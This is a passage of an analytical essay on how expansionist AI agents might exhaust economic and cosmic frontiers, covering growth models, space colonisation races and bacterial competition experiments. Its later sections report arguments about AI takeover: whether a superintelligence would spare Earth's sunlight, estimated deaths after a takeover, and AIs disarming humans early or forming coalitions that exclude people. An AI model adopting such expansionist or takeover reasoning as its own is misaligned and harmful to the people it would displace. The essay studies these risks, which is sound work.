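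Once computing power stops increasing, growth fades as it did with a fixed human workforce, unless better algorithms allow the same chips to run more automated researchers. In that case, research increases its own workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens such efficiency gains to population growth among these researchers.

Let A now stand for the quality of AI algorithms, and let the effective number of researchers be computing power C times A. With C fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so it speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. The condition for speeding up is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1. This ratio can be calculated from historical data because it equals the past growth rate of algorithm quality divided by that of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay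 a technological singularity* describes this test, in which the loop explodes if quality has grown faster than the inputs that produced it.

Suppose research effort has grown by 20 percent a year, λ = 1, and AI then takes over the research on fixed hardware. If quality had been growing by 40 percent a year, the ratio of quality growth to effort growth is 2, and quality growth rises from 40 percent to infinity in five years. If quality had been growing by only 10 percent a year, the ratio is a half, and growth falls from 10 to 5 percent within a decade. A modest error in measuring past progress can therefore reverse the forecast.

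No real quantity reaches infinity, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that diminishing returns alone can never halt progress in these equations, so any ceiling has to come from outside them. It adds one limit on how quickly a generation of AI can produce the next and another on how good AI can become. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a constraint that would apply sooner, because automated researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. A million of them sharing a fixed set of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

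In the simplest model, many weak researchers add up to a strong one, so enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls this implausible and separately tracks how many research tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them.

Better AI software is only one product. For growth in the wider economy, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production matters more than automating research. If machines can build more machines and do all the work, growth rises dramatically even without automated research, whereas automating research alone may not have that effect. One reason, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), is that growth in semi-endogenous models generally explodes once people can increase the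 supply of labour by reinvesting output. A business can do this by using its profits to create more AI workers, as an expansionist agent would, but it can't create more adult human workers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how such reinvestment could keep the software loop going when it would otherwise run short of computing power, because higher output pays for more chips and data. Growth on fixed hardware is thus a limiting case, which applies if agents can afford more chips but can't get them built or powered.

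### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti doubt that automating many tasks is enough for rapid growth. In their model, production requires a full set of tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited cooking but only one waiter still serves few customers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers, which can invert matrices at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert.

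The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and below 1 every task is essential. If AI performs tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and does so with infinite productivity, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of US output. At their preferred value, σ = 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If cognitive labour accounts for a third of costs, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

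Over time, though, machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for research that improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process at two speeds. In the first simulation, machines improve faster than people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in US private business. Economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve faster than people by 9.5 points a year, as they have in the computer industry. Growth nears 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060. If some essential tasks always need people, however, incomes stay finite and growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

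The draft of March 2026 labels its numbers preliminary, and some have since changed. In slides that Jones presented that May, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. The fast case starts from growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate. The slow case relies on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT to estimate, task by task, what machines were doing in past decades. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, the lower bound on the machines' yearly gain drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

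Jones and Tonetti briefly note that adding tasks to such a model could easily reduce output, which matters more for the question of new openings than the forecasts do. Suppose a workshop has 20 hours of labour and two essential tasks, each producing one unit an hour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is a half. Spending ten hours on each task gives an output of 5. If a third essential task appears and the workshop divides its hours equally among the three, output falls to 2.2.

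A new safety inspection that every shipment has to pass would be a task of this kind. It would make the economy poorer by this measure but create a market for inspectors. New markets can therefore open without economic growth, and an expansionist firm might profit from new requirements that benefit nobody else.

Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed. Tilling the soil, for example, counts as the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. They also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, but left it for later because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. Their growth rates therefore can't be used to forecast how many markets will exist, since the main model holds that number constant even if income explodes.

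Weak links also affect which markets pay best. As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that remain scarce, and these bottlenecks earn the high returns. Jones's slides show that information technology has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent of US value added since the mid-1980s despite enormous gains in computing, because prices fell fast. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may keep for decades, including sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

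In a weak-link economy, the best returns may lie in old trades that people already do and machines can't yet. That would undercut the hopeful argument, which depends on the best returns being at the frontier. Growth-seeking agents would have a strong reason to learn the old trades. People would be safe from competition there only until the agents could do the work, and each success elsewhere would make the remaining trades more attractive to the agents.

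A reply published in March 2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the closely related criticism that research in the Jones–Tonetti model improves all tasks together, whereas real firms would aim it at the bottlenecks, where it would earn the most. The reply also objects that the model does not treat AI research separately, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular, and that the model has no digital workers whose number grows with investment. Such workers would relieve the main drag on growth, slow-growing human labour. The reply concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

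*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In the model, growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

Links between fields can make progress accelerate even when it would die away in each field alone. Suppose a 1 percent advance in software leads to a further 0.8 percent advance in software, and the same holds for chips. Progress in each field would then shrink with every round. But if each 1 percent advance also adds 0.3 percent in the other field, a 1 percent advance in both leads to a further 1.1 percent in both, and the advances grow from one round to the next.

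In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines take over the last weak links quickly enough, so the dispute is about how long that takes. If general-purpose robots arrived within a few years, the world would be close to the fast case, and the value of σ would hardly matter.

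### When AI helps everyone's rivals

So far AI has changed how much research gets done, but Bazzichi and colleagues examine how ambitious that research is. In their model, a firm innovates by combining two existing ideas and chooses how different they are. Combining very different ideas is less likely to work, but if it does, it adds more to knowledge and earns a larger profit. It also opens more lines of research for other firms, which can then overtake the innovator sooner.

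A firm stops reaching further when the extra gain no longer covers the extra costs:

h = s + (u/e) × H/(r + H).

Here h is the proportional gain in knowledge from reaching slightly further, and s is the proportional fall in the rate of success. The last term is the loss from earlier replacement. It is large if distant discoveries open many opportunities for followers (u), and if new firms can enter without crowding one another much (low e).

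The fraction H/(r + H) measures how much the threat of replacement matters relative to ordinary discounting. With a discount rate of 5 percent, it is one sixth if a monopoly lasts a hundred years on average and four fifths if it lasts five. A firm therefore hardly cares whether its discovery helps competitors if it expects to keep its monopoly for a century, but it does care if it expects to keep it for only five years.

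AI has two effects in the model. It makes distant combinations easier relative to near ones, which lowers s and encourages firms to try them. It also makes every firm's research cheaper and more successful, so more firms enter, H rises and monopolies shorten. At first the help with distant combinations usually has the larger effect. Beyond some level of automation, shorter monopolies can reduce the reward for distant combinations so much that firms turn back to small improvements, even though AI is no worse at finding distant ones.

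In the main simulation, AI costs a fifth as much as labour for the same research task, and the chosen distance peaks when AI performs about 80 percent of tasks. In a second simulation, where distant discoveries help followers more and crowding is weaker, it peaks at about 25 percent. Knowledge growth in the second simulation keeps rising until AI performs about 70 percent of tasks, because discoveries become more frequent as they get smaller. After that, growth falls too.

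The location of the peak is a poor guide to how far the distance falls afterward. Solving the main simulation's equations with its published values gives a distance of about 0.10 without AI, 0.193 at the peak, and 0.191 when AI does nearly everything, so the fall from the peak is barely more than 1 percent. In the second simulation, the distance falls from about 0.15 at the peak to below 0.04, a loss of roughly three quarters. The reversal can therefore be negligible or drastic, depending on two or three parameters that nobody has measured.

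Bazzichi and colleagues describe the values as illustrative, and the implied time scales confirm it. In the main simulation, an average monopoly lasts about 74 years without AI and 19 years with nearly complete automation, both longer than a software firm could usually expect.

The reversal disappears in two of the paper's checks. If distant discoveries open no more opportunities than near ones, more automation always leads to more ambitious research. The same happens if crowding is severe, because extra firms then add little to the pace of replacement. If AI becomes cheaper relative to labour as knowledge grows, more firms enter and each pursues discoveries closer to existing knowledge, although total growth is higher. If AI becomes more expensive relative to labour, the opposite happens.

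In the model, welfare would rise if firms reached slightly further in their research than they choose to, whenever a discovery multiplies knowledge by less than about 2.7. This condition holds easily in the main simulation, where a discovery multiplies knowledge by at most about 1.4. A firm treats the opportunities it opens for others as a threat to its monopoly, even though they benefit society. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer patent protection could encourage firms to reach further.

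How much bolder they should be is less clear. The welfare calculation holds the number of research firms fixed. Under that assumption and the main simulation's values, the best distance becomes infinite once AI does half of the research, well before the peak at 80 percent. In the second simulation, it is infinite at every level of automation. The direction of the result may be sound, but policymakers can't use it to set the length of a patent.

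The model is also hard to apply to an AI frontier because it contains only one product. Every innovation, radical or incremental, displaces the firm that supplied the previous version. A radical discovery improves the product by more, but it never creates a new market. The model can therefore explain why AI-run firms might crowd into small improvements to existing products, where incumbents already operate, but not whether radical research would have opened other markets to them.

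Two 2025 models by the economist Joshua Gans predict the reverse order, with research becoming less ambitious at first and more ambitious later. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarize them, Gans treats AI as a tool for filling gaps between things already known. Weak or moderate AI makes work in well-understood fields easier, so researchers do more of it. Only capable AI makes it worthwhile to explore further from what is known. Modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, but very capable AI can slow growth because research spreads out and leaves knowledge sparser.

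The two accounts differ on early AI because they are based on different assumptions about what it is good at. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that any increase in automation helps distant combinations most, and Gans does not. The accounts differ on advanced AI because they treat competition differently. One of Gans's models gives each firm exclusive rights to its own part of the frontier, so no rival can overtake it and it has no reason to retreat. His other model includes rivalry among scientists only as an extension.

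Both could be right at different times. Researchers might first use AI for routine work, then take on bolder projects as it improves. They might return to small steps once everyone has the same tools and no lead lasts. If so, a period of bold AI research would be weak evidence that the frontier will stay open, since it might only mean that competitors had not caught up yet.

### What the firms in these models do not do

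In these models, whether the frontier stays open depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how soon rivals overtake an innovator, and how long essential tasks remain hard to automate. A favourable value for one doesn't offset an unfavourable value for another. For example, research could become vastly more productive and still leave little room for a newcomer if each lead lasted only a week.

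None of the models contains an agent with aims of its own. Firms maximize profit, and someone outside the firm spends that profit. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests a fixed 20 percent of output in capital and a constant share in research. Expansionist agents would invest nearly everything. In the slow simulation, this extra investment would not change the eventual growth rate, which depends on population growth and the returns to research, but the economy could approach that rate sooner.

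The incumbent on the quality ladder is as passive as the colonizer in the patch equations. An expansionist agent in the incumbent's place could use its profit to buy the challenger, sue it or hire away its engineers. If this worked, H would fall and the agent's monopoly would last longer, keeping the market closed to everyone else, including other expansionist agents.

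## Arguments about expansion into space and what follows it

An expansionist agent that ran out of new markets on Earth could still seek resources in space, which contains almost all of the universe's matter and energy. The Sun alone emits about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If any frontier could permanently keep such agents away from settled human niches, it is probably space.

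However, the percentage growth rate from expanding into space would fall over time, and in that sense space is a closing frontier even if it never ends. An AI economy that started at today's energy use and grew by 20 percent a year would need the Sun's entire output after about 170 years. It could then draw on other stars, but it could reach them no faster than light. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t. That is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a millennium. The settlers reach more new stars every year, but those stars add a smaller and smaller percentage to what they already hold.

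### A race between the stars

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how a race to colonise space would affect the colonists. In his model, colonists move between oases, which are places such as stars where resources cluster, separated by nearly empty space. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unoccupied oasis, so the first seed to land there keeps it.

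Suppose a colony grows for s years and then has resources R(s). If each seed costs C, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the flight, the colony founds

G = R(s)/(C × A)

new colonies on average. If the seeds fly a distance x at speed v, a generation takes s + x/v years, and the lineage advances at an average speed of x/(s + x/v). The lineages at the leading edge are those that make this speed as high as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

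For example, a colony might have built 100 seeds after 50 years, with one seed in 100 surviving a flight of ten light-years at half the speed of light. The flight takes 20 years, so the lineage advances ten light-years every 70 years. A rival lineage that stays 30 years longer to enjoy each star before launching its seeds advances ten light-years every century. After 10,000 years, it is more than 400 light-years behind.

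At the edge of the expansion, G, the number of surviving seeds per colony, is exactly 1. If more survived, some colonies could launch earlier or aim further and get ahead of the others. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes colonists who devote almost nothing to luxuries and use up each oasis as fast as they can, without regard for its condition after their seeds have left. This weakens the hope that expansionists will simply go elsewhere, because they use resources from the place they are leaving to make the journey.

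Most colonists eventually fall behind through bad luck. The best oases ahead of them are already occupied, and a seed may arrive to find another colony there. If only half of the landings find an open oasis, a colony has to launch twice as many seeds to found one successor. Hanson expects those who fall behind to stay longer at each oasis, accept poorer ones, and devote more resources to watching, fighting and defence. This is the closest the model comes to describing what expansionists do when openings run short. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it yields, so colonists fight mainly over newly occupied ones. Weapons that destroy an oasis from afar might take little effort to use, but they don't give the attacker its resources.

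Far behind the edge of expansion, the easily used resources could be gone, while those that take longer to exploit remain. But if a few colonists give up the race and stay, their descendants can fill the region and hold it indefinitely. Selection for speed has little influence on what these settlers want. The winners of the race therefore need not own the interior, and bounded agents could inherit much of it if some early colonists were inclined to stop.

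Hanson gives his full set of assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. The objections concern how widely the pressure for speed applies. Dai (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, suggested that if large regions share a common ancestry, only those at the borders need to race, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. *Space races* points out that Hanson's short hops between oases give selection many generations to act on, whereas settlers who cross very long distances in one flight would go through only a few.

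Hanson noted in 1998 that his analysis of space colonization might also apply to companies colonizing spaces of possible designs. But the model assumes that holding many oases makes a colonist no more productive at any of them, which fits companies badly. Hanson acknowledges that economies of scale have let people far behind past frontiers compete with people on them. A software company that already serves a hundred markets can often enter the next one more cheaply, so it could fall behind in the race for new markets and still win them later.

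### Why the first to leave may lose

Innovation usually keeps a frontier open, but it can also ruin those who reach it first. Hanson argues that as long as the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun early colonists who defied it. A ship that left today at 5 percent of the speed of light would take 85 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. If ships twice as fast became available in 30 years, one leaving then would arrive about 12 years before it.

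Colonists who are far enough away no longer have to fear the centre once growth and innovation there slow down. In Hanson's formal model, such a slowdown would also start the race into space under most of the conditions he examined. Colonists should not leave home in earnest before then, because resources that are still multiplying quickly will soon be enough to launch many more seeds.

The same could happen in markets. An AI firm that enters a new industry with this year's model may lose that industry to a firm with next year's model, so rapid innovation can hurt the first expansionists without hindering expansion itself. People benefit from the change of owner only if the later arrivals treat them better.

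A head start could still be decisive if it compounds. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant argues that a weaker power on Earth could overtake the leading economy by building the first Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the Sun. If each collector helps to build more, the late starter may never catch up, even with better technology. The outcome depends on whether technology improves faster than the early settler grows.

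### Agents that value growth itself

Most of Hanson's racers might prefer a slower race in which everyone burned less. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this situation from a harder one. When all the competitors lose from a race, they have a reason to agree on limits. An AI that wants paperclips needs matter to make them, so it too would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner.

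Carlsmith contrasts it with what he calls locust-like values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent with such values wants the galaxy only to consume it, so it would not prefer any slower race that others could offer. An expansionist firm is a less strict case, because it may reinvest everything so that its owners can be rich later, and those owners could accept a deal that left them richer.

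The difference undermines a common source of optimism, the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that an agent with good aims can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources and then spend them on something better. Copying fails if the winning strategy destroys the resources that the better aims require. It can also fail if good aims rule out lying or require protecting fragile human bodies.

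Carlsmith tentatively suggests preventing locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful, and he stresses how frightening the necessary control could be. He also concedes that he has simply assumed the hardest opponent. A real search over possible competitors might never produce one, although he suspects that competition pushes agents somewhat in that direction.

### Whether defence beats attack

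A reader of the talk replied that such competition would probably waste much less than Carlsmith feared, because the reader thought it perhaps 80 percent likely that defence beats attack in space. If so, settled regions would be safe after the frontier closed, even from neighbours who always wanted more. Carlsmith has often heard this view and doubts that anyone can be confident of it.

Millidge (2025) argues in detail that defenders have the advantage, using an imagined war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side has mature technology and controls its whole galaxy. A laser strike arrives without warning, but the attacker has to aim at positions that will be five million years out of date when the beam lands. Projectiles can correct their course on the way, but at 90 percent of the speed of light they give the defender up to about 250,000 years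 of notice, and the defender only has to nudge them off course. Invasion ships have to brake, and their exhaust reveals them. Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain, so even an AI devoted to paperclips would leave its neighbours alone.

To get this protection, a cautious civilization has to scatter into billions of moving habitats and give up efficient structures around stars, because anything on a predictable path is an easy target. The defender's advantage is also smaller over shorter distances, and Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between neighbouring star systems.

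People on Earth meet none of the defence argument's conditions. They would share a solar system with the AI agents, at distances light crosses in minutes or hours. They live on a planet whose orbit anyone can calculate centuries ahead, and they would probably have weaker technology. The argument may show that one AI civilization is safe from another, but it gives no reason to think that people are safe from an AI in the same solar system.

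Strong defence also favours whoever arrives first, whatever their aims. In the patch models without evictions, the faster type took over by filling every vacancy before the slower one could. If nobody can dislodge an occupant in space, expansionists who win the initial race keep what they took. Bounded agents benefit from strong defence only if they hold something worth defending before the race ends.

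### Earth's share of the sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the hopeful assumption that an agent with better opportunities elsewhere will leave people alone. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's daylight would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault has no reason to hand over the money just because the sum is trivial to him.

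An agent with no point of satiety will take both a distant star and Earth's sunlight if it can. The investor who ignored barbershops because a new market paid 30 percent had limited money to invest. An agent that can copy itself to do the extra work may have no such limit, in which case a better opportunity elsewhere would not stop it from also taking the worse one. Earth is safe from such an agent only if the agent would lose more than it would gain by taking it.

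Yudkowsky accepts that some AIs might stop expanding after a few gigawatts, but he argues that developers would see little profit in them and would build more ambitious ones. He adds that even for an AI with modest goals, the easiest way to achieve them might be to build a tireless successor.

The size of the frontier then matters much less for human survival than it first appears to. The bodies of eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so an AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive without using any other planet. An indifferent AI might not spare them even if it had a whole galaxy to exploit.

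### Reasons to leave Earth alone

The most developed reply accepts the arithmetic but draws the opposite conclusion, that an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them because doing so would take so little of its resources. The dispute grew out of *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), which argued that a wholly indifferent AI would harvest both the Sun and the living world. In a long comment on that post, Christiano estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. People devote larger shares of their own resources to many causes, including species they will never see.

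Keeping the planet habitable would set AI systems back mainly by delaying them. It slows industry, and distant galaxies drift out of reach in the meantime as the universe expands. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month. A month is a tiny fraction of the billions of years over which those galaxies are lost. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that AI systems that seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motive would not be enough. He still expects about half of all people to die if such a takeover happens, partly because the takeover could be violent, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent.

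Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A commenter in the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay adds that caring a little may not be enough. The commenter argues that breathable air becomes expensive if industry is dismantling the planet, and that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival will not buy them a space habitat. Another commenter replies that people are asking to keep something they already have, and that even a selfish billionaire might agree to that more readily than to giving a gift. All three are guessing about the motives of systems that nobody has built.

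How much an AI gives up by being kind also depends on competition, as both Christiano and Greenblatt recognize. A single AI that controls everything loses almost nothing by waiting a month, but competing AIs may lose a great deal. Hanson speculated in 2008 that the world economy might one day double every two weeks. At that rate, an agent that paused for four weeks would fall behind a rival by a factor of four, and even a two-day pause would give the rival a lead of about 10 percent. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The small-kindness reply is therefore weakest in a world of many expansionist agents, unless they can agree to wait together.

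Delay also determines what agents take first. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) notes that the Sun is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An agent in a hurry begins with the Sun and the planets because it needs them to build ships that go further. So the richest part of the space frontier surrounds Earth, the oldest settled niche. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth would harm the Earth's climate well before anyone blocked the Sun, so people could be in danger even if no agent wanted their land.

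Gains from trade may not be enough to protect people from AI expansion. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that the principle assumes both parties continue to exist. Suppose a family's work is worth $20,000 a year to an AI firm, but the firm could earn $50,000 a year by putting solar panels on the land that feeds and houses them. The firm gains from hiring the family if they are there anyway, but it gains more from taking the land. Only secure property rights, or the cost of overriding them, would stop it from doing so.

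Taking it could be hard, because people would resist. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks industry is unlikely to kill people passively and incidentally, since they would fight back unless they lost all power almost at once. He does not find this reassuring, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. The prospect of resistance also gives an AI a motive to disarm people early. Soares similarly argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival, and that an AI might find it easier to destroy them than to guard against that.

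Reputation might restrain an AI even if people could not. Another participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that an AI that destroyed its creators would look untrustworthy to any other powerful AI it later met. But those AIs might not see betrayal of the helpless as evidence of how it treats equals. Greenblatt also considers whether distant civilizations would compensate an AI for keeping people alive. Both ideas work only if other AIs or civilizations exist that care how the AI treats people, and if the AI takes that possibility seriously.

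### Niches that competitors create, and places they might avoid

Expansionists use up openings, but they may also create them. In a talk in December 2025, Millidge pointed to plankton, which compete fiercely for light in water that is much the same everywhere, yet remain enormously diverse. No organism can be good at everything with limited energy, so species specialize. Each species also gives others something new to live on. And when one type becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, which reduces its advantage.

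An AI economy could work the same way. If automated sales agents flooded every market, buyers would pay for agents that screened them, and others would then sell ways to get past the screening. These niches require no discoveries in physics or new territory, so competition could create openings even after other sources had run out. But they still use electricity and chips, and each one disappears if the business it depends on does.

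Diversity in a community also doesn't protect any particular member. An ocean can stay full of species while any one of them dies out. Millidge hopes that competition will favour cooperation as well, provided that agents have roughly equal power, remember how others behaved and can gain from trade. A commenter replied that AI systems might form coalitions and trust one another without including people, much as corporations can honour contracts with each other in a world where nobody is left to benefit. Millidge himself notes that AIs may be able to merge or send out exact copies of themselves. That would remove the delegation problems that have limited human empires, and one agent might end up with everything.

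In *The Limits to AIs*, written with the AI model Claude, Bardi looks for safety in places AI has little use for. Grass survives on high mountains because trees cannot grow above a certain altitude. Bardi proposes a similar treeline for AI, based on where solar panels work well. The best sites are deserts, where few people live. Clouds cut the yield by 40 to 60 percent in wet tropical forests, and the low sun makes panels inefficient above about 60 degrees latitude. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

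Clouds do not stop AI from expanding the way the treeline stops trees, because a solar panel under clouds still produces perhaps half as much. The boundary depends on price, and it moves once the better land is full. Bardi admits that AI could cover the remaining land with panels, but relies on space being more attractive. Sunlight near the Earth but above the atmosphere delivers a constant 1,360 watts per square metre, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. The cloudier land therefore remains a refuge for people only while expansion into space is cheap, which depends on launch costs and on companies' plans for orbital data centres. It would also be a poor refuge. Bardi expects AI to mine whatever minerals people have left, and thinks that a smaller human population might return to farming.

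### Permanent limits and temporary slowdowns

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on any frontier closing, because the AI he describes takes Earth's sunlight while the rest of the universe is still open. The other arguments depend on how long a frontier stays closed.

A temporary slowdown is enough to turn expansionists towards settled niches. Suppose a shortage of rockets halts expansion into space for ten years. Agents that had planned to invest there look for the next best return, which may now be cloudy farmland. When launches resume, they have no reason to tear down what they built there and give the land back. A conflict between AIs could do similar damage in days.

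Hanson's settlers can repel invaders indefinitely because he assumes that technology has stopped improving and is nearly the same for everyone. Millidge likewise assumes two sides that have discovered everything useful. If the frontier fills up while weapons keep improving, a defence that works today may fail against an attacker with another century of research. A pause in innovation would protect the settlers only until it ended. The peace that is supposed to follow expansion therefore depends on permanent limits to both territory and technology, and technology would have to reach its limit before some expansionist found an easy way to take what others held.

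## Experiments with living organisms

Nobody can watch competing agents spread between stars, but bacteria can fill a hundred small patches overnight, so researchers can set how often new patches open and see which bacteria survive.

### Setting the spreading rates by hand

In *Competition-colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities* (2012), Livingston, Matias and colleagues used two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas*, a competitor and a colonizer. Their landscapes were plastic plates with 96 small wells of growth medium, each serving as a patch. According to the paper's supplement, the competitor eliminated the colonizer within a day in 99 percent of 1,344 wells that received both.

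At the start, each strain had half of the wells. Every 24 hours the researchers measured how much of each strain the plate held, mixed a pool of cells to match, diluted it and used it to seed a fresh plate. They threw the old plate away, so a strain survived only by reaching new wells. Diluting a strain more made it reach fewer wells, so the researchers could set each strain's spreading rate. They tested 14 combinations of rates, each on three plates, for up to ten daily transfers.

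The results mostly followed the threshold model. When the strains spread equally fast, the colonizer soon died out. Both persisted when the colonizer had a moderate advantage in spreading, and the competitor died out when that advantage was very large. When both spread too slowly, both died out.

The dilutions in the supplement show that the colonizer needed a large advantage in dispersal to persist. In one treatment, each colonizer well sent out about three times as many cells as each competitor well, and the competitor quickly excluded the colonizer. In another, each colonizer well sent out about 25 times as many, the competitor spread more slowly, and the two strains coexisted.

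A second experiment, with 18 plates, started from these two treatments and cut both strains' spreading rates by the same percentage. After a cut of 70 percent, the colonizer could persist even in the treatment where it had previously died out. Its advantage was still only threefold, but the competitor now missed enough wells to leave some for the colonizer. A cut of 90 percent drove the competitor extinct. These changes took several transfers, which Livingston and colleagues interpret as a sign of extinction debt.

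A burden that falls equally on all entrants can therefore do the most harm to those that spread slowly. If every new business had to wait two more years for a permit, human trades that are slow to replace closed shops might disappear before fast-moving AI firms did.

Coexistence was also fragile. In half of the cases where the model predicted that both strains would survive, one died out (the colonizer four times and the competitor twice). Simulations suggested that both the small number of wells and variation in spreading rates contributed. The rates varied from one transfer to the next because bacteria can't be diluted perfectly. A settled trade could likewise fail after a few bad years even if average conditions favoured its survival.

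Plates with a more even mix of strains tended to produce less. The competitor grew about nine times as densely as the colonizer, so each well the colonizer held lowered the total. Diversity accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation in output. Still, someone who cared only about output would have had no reason to protect the colonizer, and people might be in the colonizer's position if AI becomes the stronger producer.

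Livingston and colleagues describe their work as an implementation of the model, not a test of the mechanisms behind it. They imposed the trade-off themselves, and they grew new cells from frozen stock before each transfer so that neither strain could evolve. The experiment shows that the equations work for real cells when their assumptions hold, but not whether organisms face the trade-off when nobody imposes it.

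### Bacteria that spread by themselves

Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities*, let bacteria swim through landscapes etched on a chip. Each landscape was a row of 85 chambers, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, joined by narrow corridors. *Escherichia coli* entered from one end and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from the other. The researchers photographed 72 landscapes every ten minutes for 48 hours.

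*E. coli* spread first, in a thin, fast wave. *P. aeruginosa* followed as a dense front, and after 12 hours it made up about 80 percent of the bacteria in an average landscape. Its share then fell to about 65 percent. In shaken flasks, which had no patches, it took over completely within 36 hours, even when *E. coli* started with ten times as many cells.

*E. coli* survived partly by moving on, but some of its cells also clumped together and blocked the corridors, which delayed *P. aeruginosa* and occasionally left *E. coli* in control of most of a landscape. The blockages did not always hold. In one case, a wave of *P. aeruginosa* bounced off a blocked corridor, but later waves with more cells eventually got through. Wetherington and colleagues therefore regard the coexistence as transient, and 48 hours is too short to show how long it would last.

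They also simulated a colonizer that spreads somewhat faster than its competitor but loses about 70 percent of direct contests. The competitor wins if interference between the two types reduces colonization by 20 percent, but both survive if the reduction is 70 percent.

An AI firm that arrives early could block better human rivals in a similar way, for instance by signing exclusive contracts with the only distributors.

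The two species also coexisted without patches, ending up about equally common on chips with one long open chamber instead of a row of small ones. Finding a fast type and a strong type side by side is therefore not enough to show that the trade-off explains their coexistence.

### Looking for the trade-off

*On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage* (Cadotte, Mai and colleagues, 2006) provides the best laboratory evidence that the trade-off arises on its own. They studied 13 species of protozoa and rotifers, which are microscopic aquatic animals. To measure colonization, they put 25 to 60 individuals of one species into one of five connected bottles and recorded how long the species took to reach all five. To measure competition, they put all 78 possible pairs of species together in jars and checked which survived. Both experiments ran for eight weeks,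 with three repetitions.

Good colonizers were usually poor competitors. The correlation between species' rankings in colonization and competition was −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. The protozoan *Tetrahymena thermophila* reached all five bottles within a week but ranked last in competition, while the rotifer *Philodina* took more than five weeks and ranked first.

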